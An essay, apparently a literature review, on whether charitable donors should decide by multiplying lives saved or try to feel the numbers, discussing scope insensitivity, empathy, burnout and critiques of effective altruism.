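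There is some evidence that compassion training also makes people more helpful. Klimecki and Singer describe a computer treasure hunt in which players could spend their scarce keys to open gates for someone else. People helped more after compassion training but not after memory training. In another experiment, compassion training made people more likely to give up a seat to someone on crutches, but mindfulness training did too.

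All these tests involve a person the participant can see, or one other player in a game. The researchers never asked anyone to choose between saving ten people and saving 1,000, so the training may strengthen what people feel for one person without bringing them any closer to ranking or matching. Klimecki and Singer also warn that constantly sharing others' suffering can lead to burnout. That is plausible for a nurse or an aid worker, but the two researchers' experiments were too short to test it.

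### What givers say about themselves

Some effective altruists have written about how it feels to use numbers to decide where to give. Those who choose to write such essays probably think about their feelings more than most givers do, and some write for organisations that want readers to donate, so their accounts can show that an experience is possible but not how common it is.

Brad Hurley, a former science journalist, has paid for more than 10,000 bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation. In The Life You Can Save's *The Faces We Don't See*, Hurley compares this with the case of Eduardo Ramos, a nine-year-old Peruvian boy who lost five sheep to a speeding taxi in 1981. After *National Geographic* published a photograph of him in tears, readers sent nearly $7,000 without being asked, and they later saw him in the magazine, smiling and holding a new sheep. Hurley has no such picture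 and "no idea" whether any of the nets saved a life or prevented a case of malaria.

Hurley could take more reassurance from the numbers, which make it almost certain that the nets saved somebody, even though Hurley can't know who. GiveWell's current figures imply one death prevented for about every 920 nets, so 10,000 nets would prevent about 11. If the deaths are independent, the chance that the nets prevented none is around one in 50,000. Even if nets were only half as effective as GiveWell estimates, that chance would be less than half a percent.

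Hurley writes that the emotional impact of helping unseen people "can be huge" for those who think past the numbers to the people they represent. This suggests that donors can feel what they would for a single person without seeing a photograph. But the essay appeared on the website of a charity that promotes effective giving, and Hurley recommends this way of thinking without describing personal feelings or saying whether it led to larger gifts.

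Tyler Alterman has written about exhaustion from treating every choice as a matter of lives, while Julia Wise, another effective altruist, argues for giving cheerfully. Someone with a sense of duty can become exhausted in Alterman's way without vivid feeling, by converting each purchase or hour of rest into a fraction of a death. A rule about how much to give might help that person more than learning to feel less, which would not address the cause.

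Givers also describe more positive motives. *Member motivations survey* quotes two people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge. Mike, from Britain, thinks lucky people should share their luck, and Patrick, from Germany, says giving effectively provides a sense of purpose and has become part of his identity. Neither mentions distress at anyone's suffering. The author chose these answers because they resonated personally, so they are weak evidence about the other pledgers, who numbered more than 6,000 by July 2021.

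Within the movement, Schubert and Caviola warn that working all the time can lead to burnout and so reduce the good a person does. *Jessica McCurdy's Shortform* draws on about four cases and on conversations with people who have seen more. McCurdy distinguishes burnout from exhaustion that a week's holiday can cure, and links burnout to doubts about whether one's work is valuable, especially when a person works hard and gets little recognition. She says she is not an expert, and four cases can't establish a cause. The cases also concern people's work, so burnout among donors could be different. But if doubt about being useful is part of the problem, a calculation like the one for Hurley's nets might help a tired giver more than another photograph of a child in need.

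## The argument for multiplying instead of feeling

Someone who pays for 10,000 bed nets probably feels much as they would have felt about 5,000, although on GiveWell's figures the second 5,000 prevent about five more deaths. Many effective altruists think givers should deal with this by trusting the arithmetic. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every life matters equally, so saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one.
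2. People's feelings do not grow in proportion to N.
3. Therefore, people who want their help to match what is at stake should decide by multiplying, not by how strongly they feel.

The claim that lives matter equally is a moral one, so no experiment can test it. Slovic thinks that people would probably endorse it when they reason deliberately, and most of the Vienna participants chose the straight line. The claim about feelings is empirical, but it doesn't depend on compassion fade, so it needs less evidence than its defenders often present. It would be false only if feelings grew in full proportion to the number of lives, and nobody has found that they do.

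Even a donor who always felt more for a larger group than for a smaller one would still need to multiply in many cases. Suppose one programme will certainly save ten people, and another, at the same cost, has a one-in-three chance of saving 40. Feeling more for 40 people than for ten doesn't settle which is better. Multiplying gives ten expected lives saved for the first programme and about 13 for the second.

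Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality whose slogan for the method is "shut up and multiply", gave an influential early statement of the argument in his short essay *Scope Insensitivity* (2007). Besides the oiled birds, he cites a survey in which residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one. In another, raising the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water 600-fold increased the amount people would pay to avoid it only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23, an exponent of about 0.22 on the power curve. He also cites the study of two refugee camps, and although later replications found the opposite preference, the payment surveys are enough to support his argument. He concludes that an effective altruist has to think with the part of the brain that handles "those unexciting inky zeroes", and not only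 the part that responds to a struggling bird.

### Daniel and the oiled birds

In *On Caring* (2014), Soares compares the feeling of concern to a meter that was built for a community of about 150 people and can't register billions. He makes the argument through a story about Daniel, a college student who meets a fundraiser for oiled birds shortly after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Daniel would normally walk on, but he has been reading about how badly people handle numbers, so he tries a calculation.

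Daniel imagines a beach where volunteers are washing birds and can't keep up. A young bird flops at his feet, and a volunteer says three minutes of washing would probably save it. He decides he would give the three minutes, or pay $3 for someone else to do it. He checks that he hasn't decided this only because he pictured the bird. Then he multiplies by the "thousands and thousands" of birds in the spill, and finds that his concern is "lower bounded by two months of hard work and/or fifty thousand dollars."

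Soares doesn't say how many birds he has in mind, and his two totals imply different numbers.

| Birds | Cost at $3 each | Time at three minutes each | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3,000 | 50 hours | A little over one week |
| 7,000 | $21,000 | 350 hours | About two months |
| 16,700 | $50,000 | 835 hours | Nearly five months |

To wash $50,000 worth of birds in two months, Daniel would have to work almost 14 hours a day without a day off. Soares offers both totals as minimums, so they don't contradict each other, and the argument works equally well with $21,000.

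Daniel doesn't spend the money on birds. He reasons that if he cares this much about birds, he must care far more about hunger, disease and war, and he can't pay for everything. At $4,000 per life, $50,000 would prevent about 12 deaths, so someone who spends it on birds at $3 each saves roughly 1,300 birds for every child they could have saved. Daniel won't pay even the first $3, although he thinks the bird is worth it. He has used multiplication to work out how much each problem matters, but he still has to compare them.

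One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objects that people have good reasons not to multiply what they would pay. Someone who offers $100 to save ten swans can't offer $1 million to save 100,000. Each extra dollar is also harder to give up, since $100 would buy a night out and $10,000 would buy a car. The reader would instead give a fair share, such as $50 if that amount from a tenth of the population would solve the problem.

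This is a sensible account of why payments barely rise with the number of birds, and it limits what Daniel can conclude. He can easily spare three minutes, but giving up two months might mean missing a term at college, so his offer for one bird doesn't commit him to the total. But this growing sacrifice doesn't justify ignoring numbers when someone has already set aside $500 and is choosing where to send it, because the sacrifice is the same whichever charity receives the money.

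### Where the $3 comes from

Soares writes that "our feelings lie to us", but Daniel's calculation begins with a feeling. He arrives at $3 per bird by imagining one bird and noticing what he would do for it. If he had felt nothing for that bird, he would have had nothing to multiply. So the method uses feeling at the scale where Soares thinks it works, and arithmetic at larger scales. In the terms used earlier, it needs one-life feeling but not matching.

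In *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, Schwitzgebel (2025) traces the idea of starting from an existing concern to the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who urged people to extend their concern for those nearby to people further away. Unlike Mengzi, Soares would be satisfied if people extended their actions in this way, even if their concern did not follow.

The starting value is only as reliable as the feeling behind it. Daniel might have said $1 on a bad day or $10 after seeing a photograph, and every later figure would have changed in proportion. Some effective altruists also apply the argument to farmed shrimp, for which most people feel nothing. They have to base the value of one shrimp on a judgment about whether it can suffer and how much, so even the starting value comes from argument rather than feeling.

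### One boy in Gaza

Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly that feeling is too weak, while the blogger Scott Alexander worries more about what would happen if people obeyed a strong feeling. In *My Heart Of Hearts*, Alexander retells an aid worker's account of a boy who arrived at a hospital in Gaza and refused to put down his backpack, because it held part of his dead brother's body. Alexander's small son asks for his sister as soon as he wakes up, and Alexander couldn't read the story without imagining his son in the boy's place. He confesses that in his heart of hearts he would kill everyone in the region, on both sides, to give the boy his brother back.

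He then explains why he shouldn't act on this. Other people there have equally sad stories that don't happen to remind him of his children, or that no journalist has written down. Some of the people he killed would have had brothers too. And if his own country were being bombed, he would want any foreigner with influence to make the most careful decision possible, rather than follow whichever article had moved them most.

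Alexander describes principle as a stronger and more rigorous version of his grief, "better by its own values". He thinks parents do something similar when they love their children through a tantrum, keeping to a commitment while their feelings change. He admits he can't feel emotion for everyone in Gaza, but doesn't accept that this makes his concern insincere, since anyone can see that "a million is made out of a million ones" and act on it.

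Some effective altruists treat that line as a summary of their whole movement. When critics accuse them of caring about numbers more than people, they reply that the accusation better fits those who help only when a story upsets them, because such people give more weight to their own reactions than to the victims. This reply is unfair to donors who don't know that one charity does far more than another, but it answers the charge that counting people is a way of not caring about them.

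### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues more generally against being guided by feeling. By "empathy" he means feeling what another person feels, and he doesn't object to understanding other people or wishing them well. In *Against Empathy*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Bloom (2016) compares empathy to a spotlight. It makes people help whoever is in the beam, but they can easily point it at the wrong person, and it doesn't show how many others are in the dark.

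His best example is an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson. People read about Sheri Summers, a dying girl waiting for a treatment that would ease her pain. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed the treatment more. Most people left the list alone. Those whom Batson asked to imagine how she felt were more willing to move her ahead of the other children, whom nobody had described to them.

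Bloom also imagines a vaccination programme that saves many children but kills one girl. The public would feel for her family and might demand that the programme close, but nobody could feel for the children it had saved, because nobody knows who they are. Similarly, neither the families helped by a malaria programme nor the donors who pay for it know which children it saved.

In a passage from his book quoted by Masaba, Bloom calls empathy "innumerate, favoring the one over the many." The description of empathy as innumerate has held up well, but the claim that it favors the one over the many relies on experiments comparing one victim with eight, and larger studies have mostly failed to repeat their results. Some of his historical claims are also doubtful. He blames lynchings in the American South partly on white people's empathy for supposed victims, but Stanford Social Innovation Review's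 *Against Empathy* objects that much more of that violence was cold, calculated terrorism.

A common objection to Bloom is that nobody would help without some emotional push. He agrees, and credits the point to David Hume, but thinks motives other than empathy can supply it, including guilt, concern for reputation and above all compassion. Bloom says compassion doesn't need to be for a particular person, so people can feel it for disaster victims in general or for those not yet born. He also says it energises people while empathy exhausts them, but the small training studies by Klimecki and Singer can't establish a claim that strong.

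So Bloom rejects one kind of feeling as a guide but keeps another as a motive. The philosopher Peter Singer, replying to him in *Boston Review*, cites effective altruists as proof that this can work. His impression is that they aren't especially empathetic and rarely mention being moved. He quotes Rachel Maley, a pianist in Chicago, who learned that the money she spent on her gym membership could pay to cure blindness and wrote that "Numbers turned me into an altruist." Law and colleagues' survey partly supports him, since effective altruists reported about as much sympathy as other people, but it doesn't show that they could have done without that sympathy.

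GiveWell's *Excited altruism* describes its author's passion for doing as much good as possible, and treats calculation as part of that passion rather than something that requires suppressing it. Calculation may also weaken this kind of motive less than it weakened sympathy for Rokia in Small and colleagues' experiments.

### Is it callous to override sympathy?

Someone might accept all of this and still think that a person who ignores the sufferer in front of them has a character flaw. Michael Slote defends this view with a case about trapped miners. Rescuing them would use up money that could instead buy safety equipment, which would save more miners in later years. Slote thinks that anyone who prefers to buy the equipment is lacking in empathy and acts less well for that reason.

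Chappell (2019), in *Overriding Virtue*, replies that it would be self-indulgent to rank our emotions above other people's lives. He asks what miners would choose if they cared only about themselves and didn't know whether they were trapped now or would be in danger later. They would buy the equipment, since that gives each miner a better chance of surviving. Chappell assumes that this is a fair way to choose. Slote could deny that, but he would then have to explain why to the future miners.

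On Chappell's account, multiplying settles what to do, but givers should still feel sympathy for the people they pass over. He proposes a virtue he calls abstract benevolence, a readiness to let reasons about the world as a whole override the pull of the most visible need. A giver who walks past a homeless shelter on the way to fund a better charity abroad should still feel torn. Someone choosing between two £20 notes has no reason for regret, because one note replaces the other completely. People don't replace each other like that, so those who go without help still deserve sympathy.

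### Slovic's version for societies

Slovic makes a similar argument about governments. He thinks that vivid reporting could make a genocide feel real to people, as could inviting survivors to tell their stories in other countries. But he concludes that "we cannot rely on" such feelings, because they are hard to sustain and favour sensational stories close to home. In 2004, the nightly news on the American network NBC covered the killing in Darfur for a total of five minutes. In Rwanda, the commander of the UN peacekeepers believed that 5,500 more troops could have saved tens of thousands of people, but they arrived only after about 800,000 had died.

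He therefore wants to rely on moral argument where feeling fails, through laws and institutions that compel governments to act once they know about a genocide. If a country commits itself in advance, its response no longer depends on how its citizens feel at the time.

Slovic admits that the world has already tried this. The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in December 1948. The United States took 40 years to ratify it, in a weakened form, after Senator William Proxmire had made 3,211 speeches in its favour. The deciding factor was Ronald Reagan's wish to make up for an embarrassing visit to a cemetery where SS officers were buried. When Saddam Hussein's government then set out to destroy Iraq's rural Kurds, the Reagan administration put economic and political interests first and sided with Hussein's government.

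Slovic proposes designing better institutions, but the history suggests a difficulty with any version of this plan. Officials still have to decide whether to apply a law, and if the public feels little, they face no penalty for ignoring it. Private donors have less of this problem because a monthly donation, once set up, can continue without any further feeling. Most of the Swedes who signed up for monthly gifts after the photograph of Alan Kurdi were still giving months after the surge in donations had ended.

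### Dividing instead of multiplying

One objection accepts that people's feelings about one person and about many are inconsistent, but asks why they should change their feelings about many to match their feelings about one. *Questioning the Foundations of EA* (Wei Dai, 2022) returns to an argument Dai had earlier called "Shut Up and Divide?". Dai felt little concern for humanity as a whole, and inferred that it made no sense to care much about any one stranger in the news.

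The two methods give very different values for the birds in the oil survey. Multiplying Daniel's $3 for one bird gives $6,000 for 2,000 birds, while dividing the $80 that people offered for 2,000 birds gives four cents per bird. Both answers value every bird equally, so we can't use the principle of equal value to choose between them.

One commenter replies that human feelings evolved in groups of a few hundred people at most, so they are more trustworthy at that scale. Another objects that the same argument would justify scaling up the contempt for outsiders that also evolved in those groups, which nobody wants. Dai makes the same point about raids on neighbouring tribes. Evolution in small groups explains why feeling has limits, but not why people should regard those limits as mistakes.

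A better reply appeals to the desires people want to have. One effective altruist admits to having no apparent desire to help strangers much of the time, but would like to have that desire and has no matching wish to care less. This gives anyone like that a reason to generalise their urge to help rather than their indifference, because only multiplying fits the kind of person they hope to be. The same commenter admits that this changes the case for effective altruism, since advocates usually ask people to generalise their occasional urge to help and overlook their more frequent indifference. The reply also doesn't work for someone who is content not to care.

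In *Leveling up impartiality*, Chappell argues that caring is also the more accurate response. In his view, when we get to know someone, we discover things that make them worth caring about. Those things were true before we met, so our earlier indifference came from ignorance. Strangers presumably have such qualities too, so we should care more about them.

Dai doubts that affection works this way. Fathers care about children they have never seen, and some couples care less for each other the longer they are married. Dai asks what share of their acquaintances people would save from drowning ahead of a slightly nearer stranger, and expects it to be low. Chappell says 90% to 99%, and the two conclude that their minds may differ. Chappell adds that his argument is about good reasons for caring, not its causes. Even if kinship explains most of our affection, he says, we may still learn something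 true about people by loving them.

Chappell's argument fits the research on birds rather well. If Kahneman and his coauthors are right, people who offered $80 had pictured one bird and ignored the number, so dividing $80 by 2,000 doesn't reveal what they think a bird is worth. Dai could respond that Daniel's $3 is also only a reaction to a picture, but Daniel at least thought about what he was valuing.

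*Boredom vs scope insensitivity* raises the question of why fading concern should count as an error when hardly anyone thinks that growing bored with a song is one. The difference is probably that boredom is about the listener's own experience, which changes with repetition, while nothing is being repeated for the thousandth child to die of malaria.

Dai claims only that the apparent symmetry should leave people less certain, and doesn't recommend indifference. Alexander would probably agree that consistency alone can't decide the matter. He says he would at least like to consider generalising towards more empathy, which is a choice about what to value, not a result of arithmetic.

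### Different intuitions, bad inputs and endless demands

A reader can also admire "On Caring" without sharing its starting intuitions. Soares calls every death tragic whatever the cause, while many people think a child's death from a preventable disease is much worse than the peaceful death of an 80-year-old. They can give these deaths different values and still multiply, much as GiveWell assigns a specific value to preventing the death of a child under five.

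The argument is harder to apply to someone who doesn't feel the weight of the world's suffering at all, perhaps because most people seem fairly happy to them and some inequality will always exist. They might want to fix a broken system for the satisfaction of it, or to learn mathematics or write novels, and see no reason to put helping others above everything else. The argument doesn't commit them to multiplying, because it assumes that people already want their help to match what is at stake.

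Another worry is that multiplying passes on every mistake in full. Someone whose feelings barely change with the numbers will hardly react if a charity exaggerates its results tenfold, whereas someone who multiplies will value it ten times too highly. Errors can also compound. In its Nigerian example, GiveWell multiplies four estimates to find how many deaths the money prevents. If each were one and a half times too high, saving a life would really cost about $15,000 instead of $3,000. And a donor who always picks the charity with the best estimate will tend to pick charities whose estimates are too favorable.

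*Drowning children are rare* (2019) criticises advocates for basing confident promises about lives saved on GiveWell's figures, despite GiveWell's warning against taking them literally. A commenter on *Good judgment with numbers* suggests that critics hear any number as a claim to certainty, but still finds a version of their criticism fair. The best defence of using the estimates is that donors mostly need to compare charities. If one charity is 100 times as effective as another, as Caviola and colleagues' experts thought, a fivefold error still leaves a 20-fold difference. This defence fails when two charities have similar estimates, and a donor might as well choose between them on other grounds. Following one's feelings doesn't avoid the problem, because feelings that don't change with the numbers ignore good estimates as well as bad ones.

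The last objection is that once Daniel has done his sums, every problem becomes his and he can't possibly do enough. Soares says he doesn't want to make anyone feel guilty, but he does recommend a sort of desperation, which comes from realising that one would devote a lifetime to the world's hundredth-largest problem if there weren't 99 larger ones.

The argument doesn't require this. It concerns how to compare ways of helping, and a further premise would be needed to establish how much of their lives people owe. Chappell thinks people should help as effectively as they can, but leaves open how much room they may keep for their own projects. *Drowning children are rare* cites an essay that treats the Giving What We Can pledge as a negotiated compromise between giving everything and what people can manage. Someone who has pledged a tenth of their income can multiply when deciding where to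 send it without committing to give more.

Tomasik (2009), in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*, grants that it may be too much to expect people to multiply when deciding where every cent goes. Yudkowsky's compromise is to buy warm feelings and good results separately. A donor with $5,000 might give $50 to a local family whose story touched them and send the other $4,950 wherever it will save the most lives. This gives up 1% of the good the money could have done, and the donor no longer needs to get any feeling from the larger gift.

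## The argument for trying to feel the numbers

On Yudkowsky's plan, a donor can send $4,950 to save lives and feel nothing about it. Some effective altruists would rather feel something about that gift too, for one or more of four reasons:

- Motivation: people act on what moves them.
- Honesty: people should face what their choices do.
- Judgment: feeling can catch errors that calculation misses.
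- Fittingness: a greater loss calls for greater sorrow.

Each reason supports some senses of "feeling the numbers" better than others.

| Reason | Matching | Ranking | One-life feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Likely to overwhelm people | Adds little | Supported |
| Honesty | Not required | Knowing which number is larger is enough | Gives the figure a meaning |
| Judgment | Can't check the number that produced it | Same problem | Can reveal what the figure leaves out |
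| Fittingness | Supported in principle | Supported | Supported, but not enough |

### What moves people to give

One effective altruist who asks readers to pledge part of their income tells them to think of stories instead of numbers. The writer quotes a 35-year-old single mother with advanced colon cancer who hopes to live until her baby is old enough to remember her. The writer also describes Abdul, a boy of about five who was often ill and went blind whenever it got dark, until Helen Keller Intl treated his lack of vitamin A. A paragraph about a stranger's life makes the writer feel willing to give up a holiday or two to help.

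Another effective altruist has met donors who accept the case for saving the most lives but aren't moved by GiveWell's data, so they keep giving to their own communities. A reader who analyses the costs and benefits of public programmes for a living has the same problem: they understand the statistics but feel no connection to the recommended charity, and are more likely to give to something that feels closer. More facts wouldn't help such donors because they already have the facts.

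*Binding Fuzzies and Utilons Together* responds to Yudkowsky's advice to buy "fuzzies" (warm feelings) and "utilons" (units of good done) separately. It accepts this advice for individuals but proposes that the movement as a whole try to combine the two, partly to keep existing members motivated. It notes that the Make-A-Wish Foundation's website greets visitors with a sick child, while the Against Malaria Foundation's emphasises statistics.

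The evidence for this proposal is thin. The essay cites Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis of the identifiable victim effect, whose small average effect almost vanished when Maier and colleagues corrected for publication bias. It also cites experiments in which workers became much more productive after emotional contact with the people they were helping, but cautions that no replications are known. It suggests a better test, in which a charity would send a beneficiary's video to a random half of its donors, then ask all of them whether they intend to give again. Counting their later gifts would be better still.

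A psychologist who commented on the essay worries that such appeals could harm people if they succeeded. Make-A-Wish can show one dying child because most people can bear it, but the psychologist has stopped assigning students an essay on wild animal suffering because it can cause serious depression and even panic attacks. Matching feeling to the numbers would also produce far more feeling than a donor could use. Someone with $4,000 to spare needs enough motivation to give it, and grieving for several hundred thousand more deaths wouldn't give them more money to donate.

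So motivation is a reason to try to feel for a single life, mainly for people who give little or nothing. It is a weaker reason for people who already give a lot. In the survey of effective altruists and kidney donors, the more empathetic effective altruists did not clearly give a larger share of their income.

### Facing what one's choices do

Honesty could be a reason to pay attention even if doing so raised no extra money. *Killing the ants*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), describes how ants got into the kitchen drawers and beds of a house he shared. The housemates eventually put out a sugary bait containing borax, a slow poison that ants carry back to the colony. Carlsmith agreed to the plan but didn't put out the bait himself. He had also declined to crush the ants, though that might have been more humane.

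When he said "may we be forgiven," his girlfriend answered that there was no forgiveness. He realised he had been hoping for a pass from some moral authority instead of looking at the ants. He still doesn't know whether killing them was right, but he thinks people who kill something should "look it in the eyes" as they do it.

Carlsmith extends this to things people let die because they put something else first. A donor who spends $4,000 on a holiday or gives it to a museum has made such a choice. Even a donor who pays for malaria medicine has deaths to face, because most of the people expected to die still do.

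But Carlsmith says people needn't dwell on such things all the time, or always feel the emotions that fit them. He also noticed that he could "feel bad" about the ants in a performative way, without taking responsibility for what he had done. Being honest therefore requires attention more than intense feeling. A person can admit that ten deaths are worse than one without feeling ten times as sad. It is harder to see how someone could face a figure that brings nothing to mind, and this is the best argument from honesty for one-life feeling.

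Carlsmith also imagines people who have lived happily for centuries, dancing on the grass and cooking over open fires. Then a scientist invents a microscope and discovers that every dance and fire destroys part of an intricate civilisation of tiny creatures. Carlsmith asks whether these people would take a pill to forget. He leaves the response up to them, but the creatures are real whatever they do. A cost-per-life estimate can be as unwelcome as the scientist's discovery, because people who were content with their spending learn from it what else the money could have done.

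### Errors that calculation misses

One online writer distinguished "Soares-style caring", which meant overriding gut feelings and deciding by cold calculation, from "Carlsmith-style caring", which meant trying to bring gut feelings into line with the suffering one knows about, including suffering one causes. The writer thought the second was safer for people with mistaken beliefs, because mistakes can do more damage the harder someone pursues a goal, and human limits would keep a person guided by feeling from going as far wrong.

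The writer gave up the labels after a reader doubted that Soares would recommend overriding feelings. The writer agreed that the description was unfair and thought "System 1 caring" and "System 2 caring" would have been better. Psychologists use "System 1" for fast, intuitive thinking and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking. The first version was also unfair to Carlsmith, who doesn't ask people to keep their feelings in line with all the world's suffering.

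Another reader objected that this kind of caution gives up some expected good for a better result in the most likely case. The writer replied that such caution could be just as ambitious while taking uncertainty more seriously. Neither gave an example of an error that someone had caught because of a feeling.

Feeling is unlikely to catch errors in the numbers. A donor whose feelings matched the numbers would be misled by an exaggerated estimate, just as someone who multiplies would be. Imagining one child is more useful, because it can show what a calculation leaves out. Someone who pictures a child with severe malaria may realise that sparing her the illness has value even if she would have survived, which a cost-per-life estimate doesn't count.

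A case from Haiti shows how feeling for one person can both improve and distort judgment. *We are in triage every second of every day* (Elmore, 2016) retells a radio story about Nathalie, a patient with heart failure at an American-run hospital after an earthquake killed her family. Oxygen was scarce, so the triage nurses decided to give her no more and send her to a Haitian hospital, where she would probably die. Sheri Fink, a reporter who had grown fond of her, rode with her in the ambulance. A doctor at the Haitian hospital drained fluid from her lungs and got her through the crisis without extra oxygen.

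Elmore objects that the programme never mentions the patients who received the oxygen. Fink probably wouldn't have wanted them to die either, had she met them. But one reader concludes that Nathalie survived because someone kept looking for a solution after the protocol offered her no more help. The doctor could use the same treatment again and save oxygen for others. A donor thousands of miles away can't find a treatment by looking harder at a patient, though, so close attention has this benefit mainly for people on the spot.

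In *Taking Our Feelings Towards Animals Seriously*, Eckl warns against treating feelings as evidence. He argues that writers on animal ethics have come to use gut reactions to reject conclusions that seem demanding or repulsive. If feeling inevitably shapes moral thinking, people should be more careful with it. This suggests that a donor's bad feeling about a recommendation is a reason to check its assumptions, but not to discard the recommendation if they hold up.

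### When sorrow fits

The argument from fittingness is the only one of the four that directly supports matching. Philosophers commonly hold that an emotion is fitting only if its object deserves it and it is as strong as the object deserves. Terror at a small risk isn't fitting, even if mild worry would be. If every death is equally bad and the badness adds up, a thousand deaths deserve a thousand times as much sorrow as one.

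For people with limited feelings, however, matching conflicts with one-life feeling. Suppose the strongest sorrow a person can feel is S. To match 500,000 deaths, their sorrow for a single death, the loss they can best grasp, could be no greater than S/500,000, which is too small to notice. If they grieve deeply for one child, they can feel almost no additional sorrow for a second. Ranking has a milder version of the same problem, because the differences in sorrow between one number and the next become too small to feel.

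Even if great sorrow would fit, it doesn't follow that anyone should feel it. In a 2000 paper that the philosopher Vida Yao calls "now-canonical", Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion is accurate from whether it is morally proper to feel it. A racist joke may be funny, so amusement fits it, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. Anyone who infers that the joke isn't funny because it's wrong to laugh commits what they call the moralistic fallacy. The same distinction rules out the opposite inference, that you ought to feel sorrow because sorrow would fit.

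*Rational Sentimentalism*, a review of D'Arms and Jacobson's later book of that name, adds that virtuous people don't fear everything fearsome. Presumably they don't mourn everything worth mourning either. People die every minute, and a guest who enjoys a wedding meanwhile has done nothing wrong. Yao argues that some moral criticisms of emotion are not fallacious. Perhaps a person who is never moved by any mass death has failed to see something. But this would show only that people should sometimes be moved, not that their sorrow must grow with the number of deaths.

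It is also debatable whether distant deaths call for feelings as strong as deaths close to us. One effective altruist, drawing on the philosopher Graham Oddie, compares moral feeling to eyesight. Distant things look smaller, but this doesn't mislead anyone who remembers their real size. When a friend dies, we also grieve the loss of the friendship, so feeling less sorrow for a stranger need not imply that the stranger's life was worth less.

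Adam Smith's humane European, who sleeps soundly after the earthquake in China, would then be wrong only if he thought the earthquake mattered less than losing his finger. An essay in Law & Liberty uses the same passage to suggest that there may be some wisdom in the saying "charity begins at home". The comparison with eyesight counts against the saying, because a sailor who knows that a distant ship is large doesn't steer by how small it looks.

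### How much sorrow is useful

One effective altruist thinks that twice the suffering is twice as bad and that being twice as sad about it would reflect reality better, but she doesn't want her sadness to scale that way. Accurate emotions are often useful, as when people fear car crashes more than lions, but the benefits of feeling more don't keep growing in proportion to the suffering. She doesn't know which emotions would do the most to improve the world, but she doubts that they are the proportionate ones.

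She also doubts that she can take in even one life. In her most open moments, she can hold in mind about as much as she experiences in a typical hour. She puts this at less than 1/140,000 of what she has felt in her life (24 years contain about 140,000 waking hours). If she is right, one-life feeling can at most mean feeling part of a life's value strongly.

She thinks a life can be a "bargain" at a few thousand dollars only because other people undervalue it so badly. She finds it "desperately sad" to have to choose whom to help, and worries about forgetting this, or denying that an ocean of sorrow would be the correct response. Feeling that sorrow would be both impossible and debilitating. She can't emotionally grasp everything she does and fails to do, and wouldn't choose to if she could, so effective altruism is for her "a leap of faith". But she thinks it is good to remind herself occasionally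 of what she is missing.

A reader suggested feeling neutral about the lives nobody saves and joyful about the lives people do save, since sadness tends to reduce motivation. She replied that bad outcomes motivate her, perhaps because she is naturally happy, and that people probably differ. The reader's plan might be easier to live with, but it isn't very honest, because it means deciding in advance not to be troubled by the deaths one's choices don't prevent. Under her own plan, she stays aware of those deaths but gives up most of the feeling about them.

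In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) explains why someone who cares about results might choose to have emotions that don't track them. Consequentialists judge an act by how much good it does, but Railton argues that they needn't calculate all the time. His "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living in whatever way does the most good, and uses whatever habits of thought and feeling serve that aim.

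He compares this to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. On a coach's advice, the player learns to love the game for its own sake, and plays better. He isn't deceiving himself, because he knows why he started and would have stopped if his game had got worse. A giver could likewise try to care more about individual children because it might sustain their giving, and the care would still be real.

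Railton's main example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife, Linda, and normally sees her every other week. When she seems depressed, he buys an extra ticket to visit her, though he knows the fare could do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says the visit is the wrong act by consequentialist standards. But if Juan were the kind of person who would have stayed at home, he might also be more cynical and self-centred, and do less good over his lifetime. So he may be right to have a character that sometimes leads him to do the wrong thing.

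However, Railton's argument excuses an attachment only if loosening it would make Juan less helpful overall, and people can easily persuade themselves that it would. Railton also thinks some distance from one's feelings is healthy, because strong affection can stop people from seeing what someone needs.

### Love and triage

Some critics think effective altruism has a deeper problem than a lack of motivation or useful emotions. Crary (2021), in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, objects that effective altruists' recommendations treat who receives help as irrelevant. She thinks their abstract approach leaves out an engaged response to people's circumstances. In the foreword to *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022), edited by Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer, the philosopher Lara Buchak reports a common worry among Christians she has spoken to that maximising lives saved per dollar leaves no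 room to love a neighbour as an individual, who deserves attention whatever the cost of helping.

In the same volume, Mara-Daria Cojocaru draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch to argue that love is a way of learning what is good. Simple, widely shared ideas of the good may be enough in public life, where counting can be appropriate, but people discover more complex goods in private life by looking closely at a particular person. This is a serious objection to trying to do without attachments, because a donor who had never loved anyone would have little idea of the value of a life saved for $4,000.

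Sullivan, in *Wilde Lectures in Natural and Comparative Religion*, proposes an alternative called "Affective Altruism", based on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a stranger injured by the road. Under her ethic of love, people should be open to interruption and emotionally vulnerable. She herself raises the objection that the Samaritan could have used the two denarii he spent at the inn, roughly a week's wages, to make the road safer for many other travellers.

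Effective altruists reply that choosing whom to help can itself express compassion. In *On Triage* (2005), Tomasik imagines a military doctor with one bag of pain medicine who comes across hundreds of wounded soldiers. Help is 30 minutes away. Nobody would accept it if he treated five soldiers and then read a comic book, or used most of the medicine on men with minor wounds because they lay closest. He looks for those in the worst pain because he cares about them. Tomasik calls this "warm and calculating", and adds that people should respect the limits of their willpower. Elmore similarly argues that every use of money helps some people and not others, so a donor who refuses to choose leaves the choice to chance.

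Tomasik's triage example answers the charge that setting priorities is callous, as does Chappell's argument that people can still feel sympathy for those they decide not to help. But the example doesn't show that effective altruists have that sympathy, since an indifferent doctor could treat the same soldiers in the same order. The critics can therefore accept it and still ask donors to regard the people they help as more than units.

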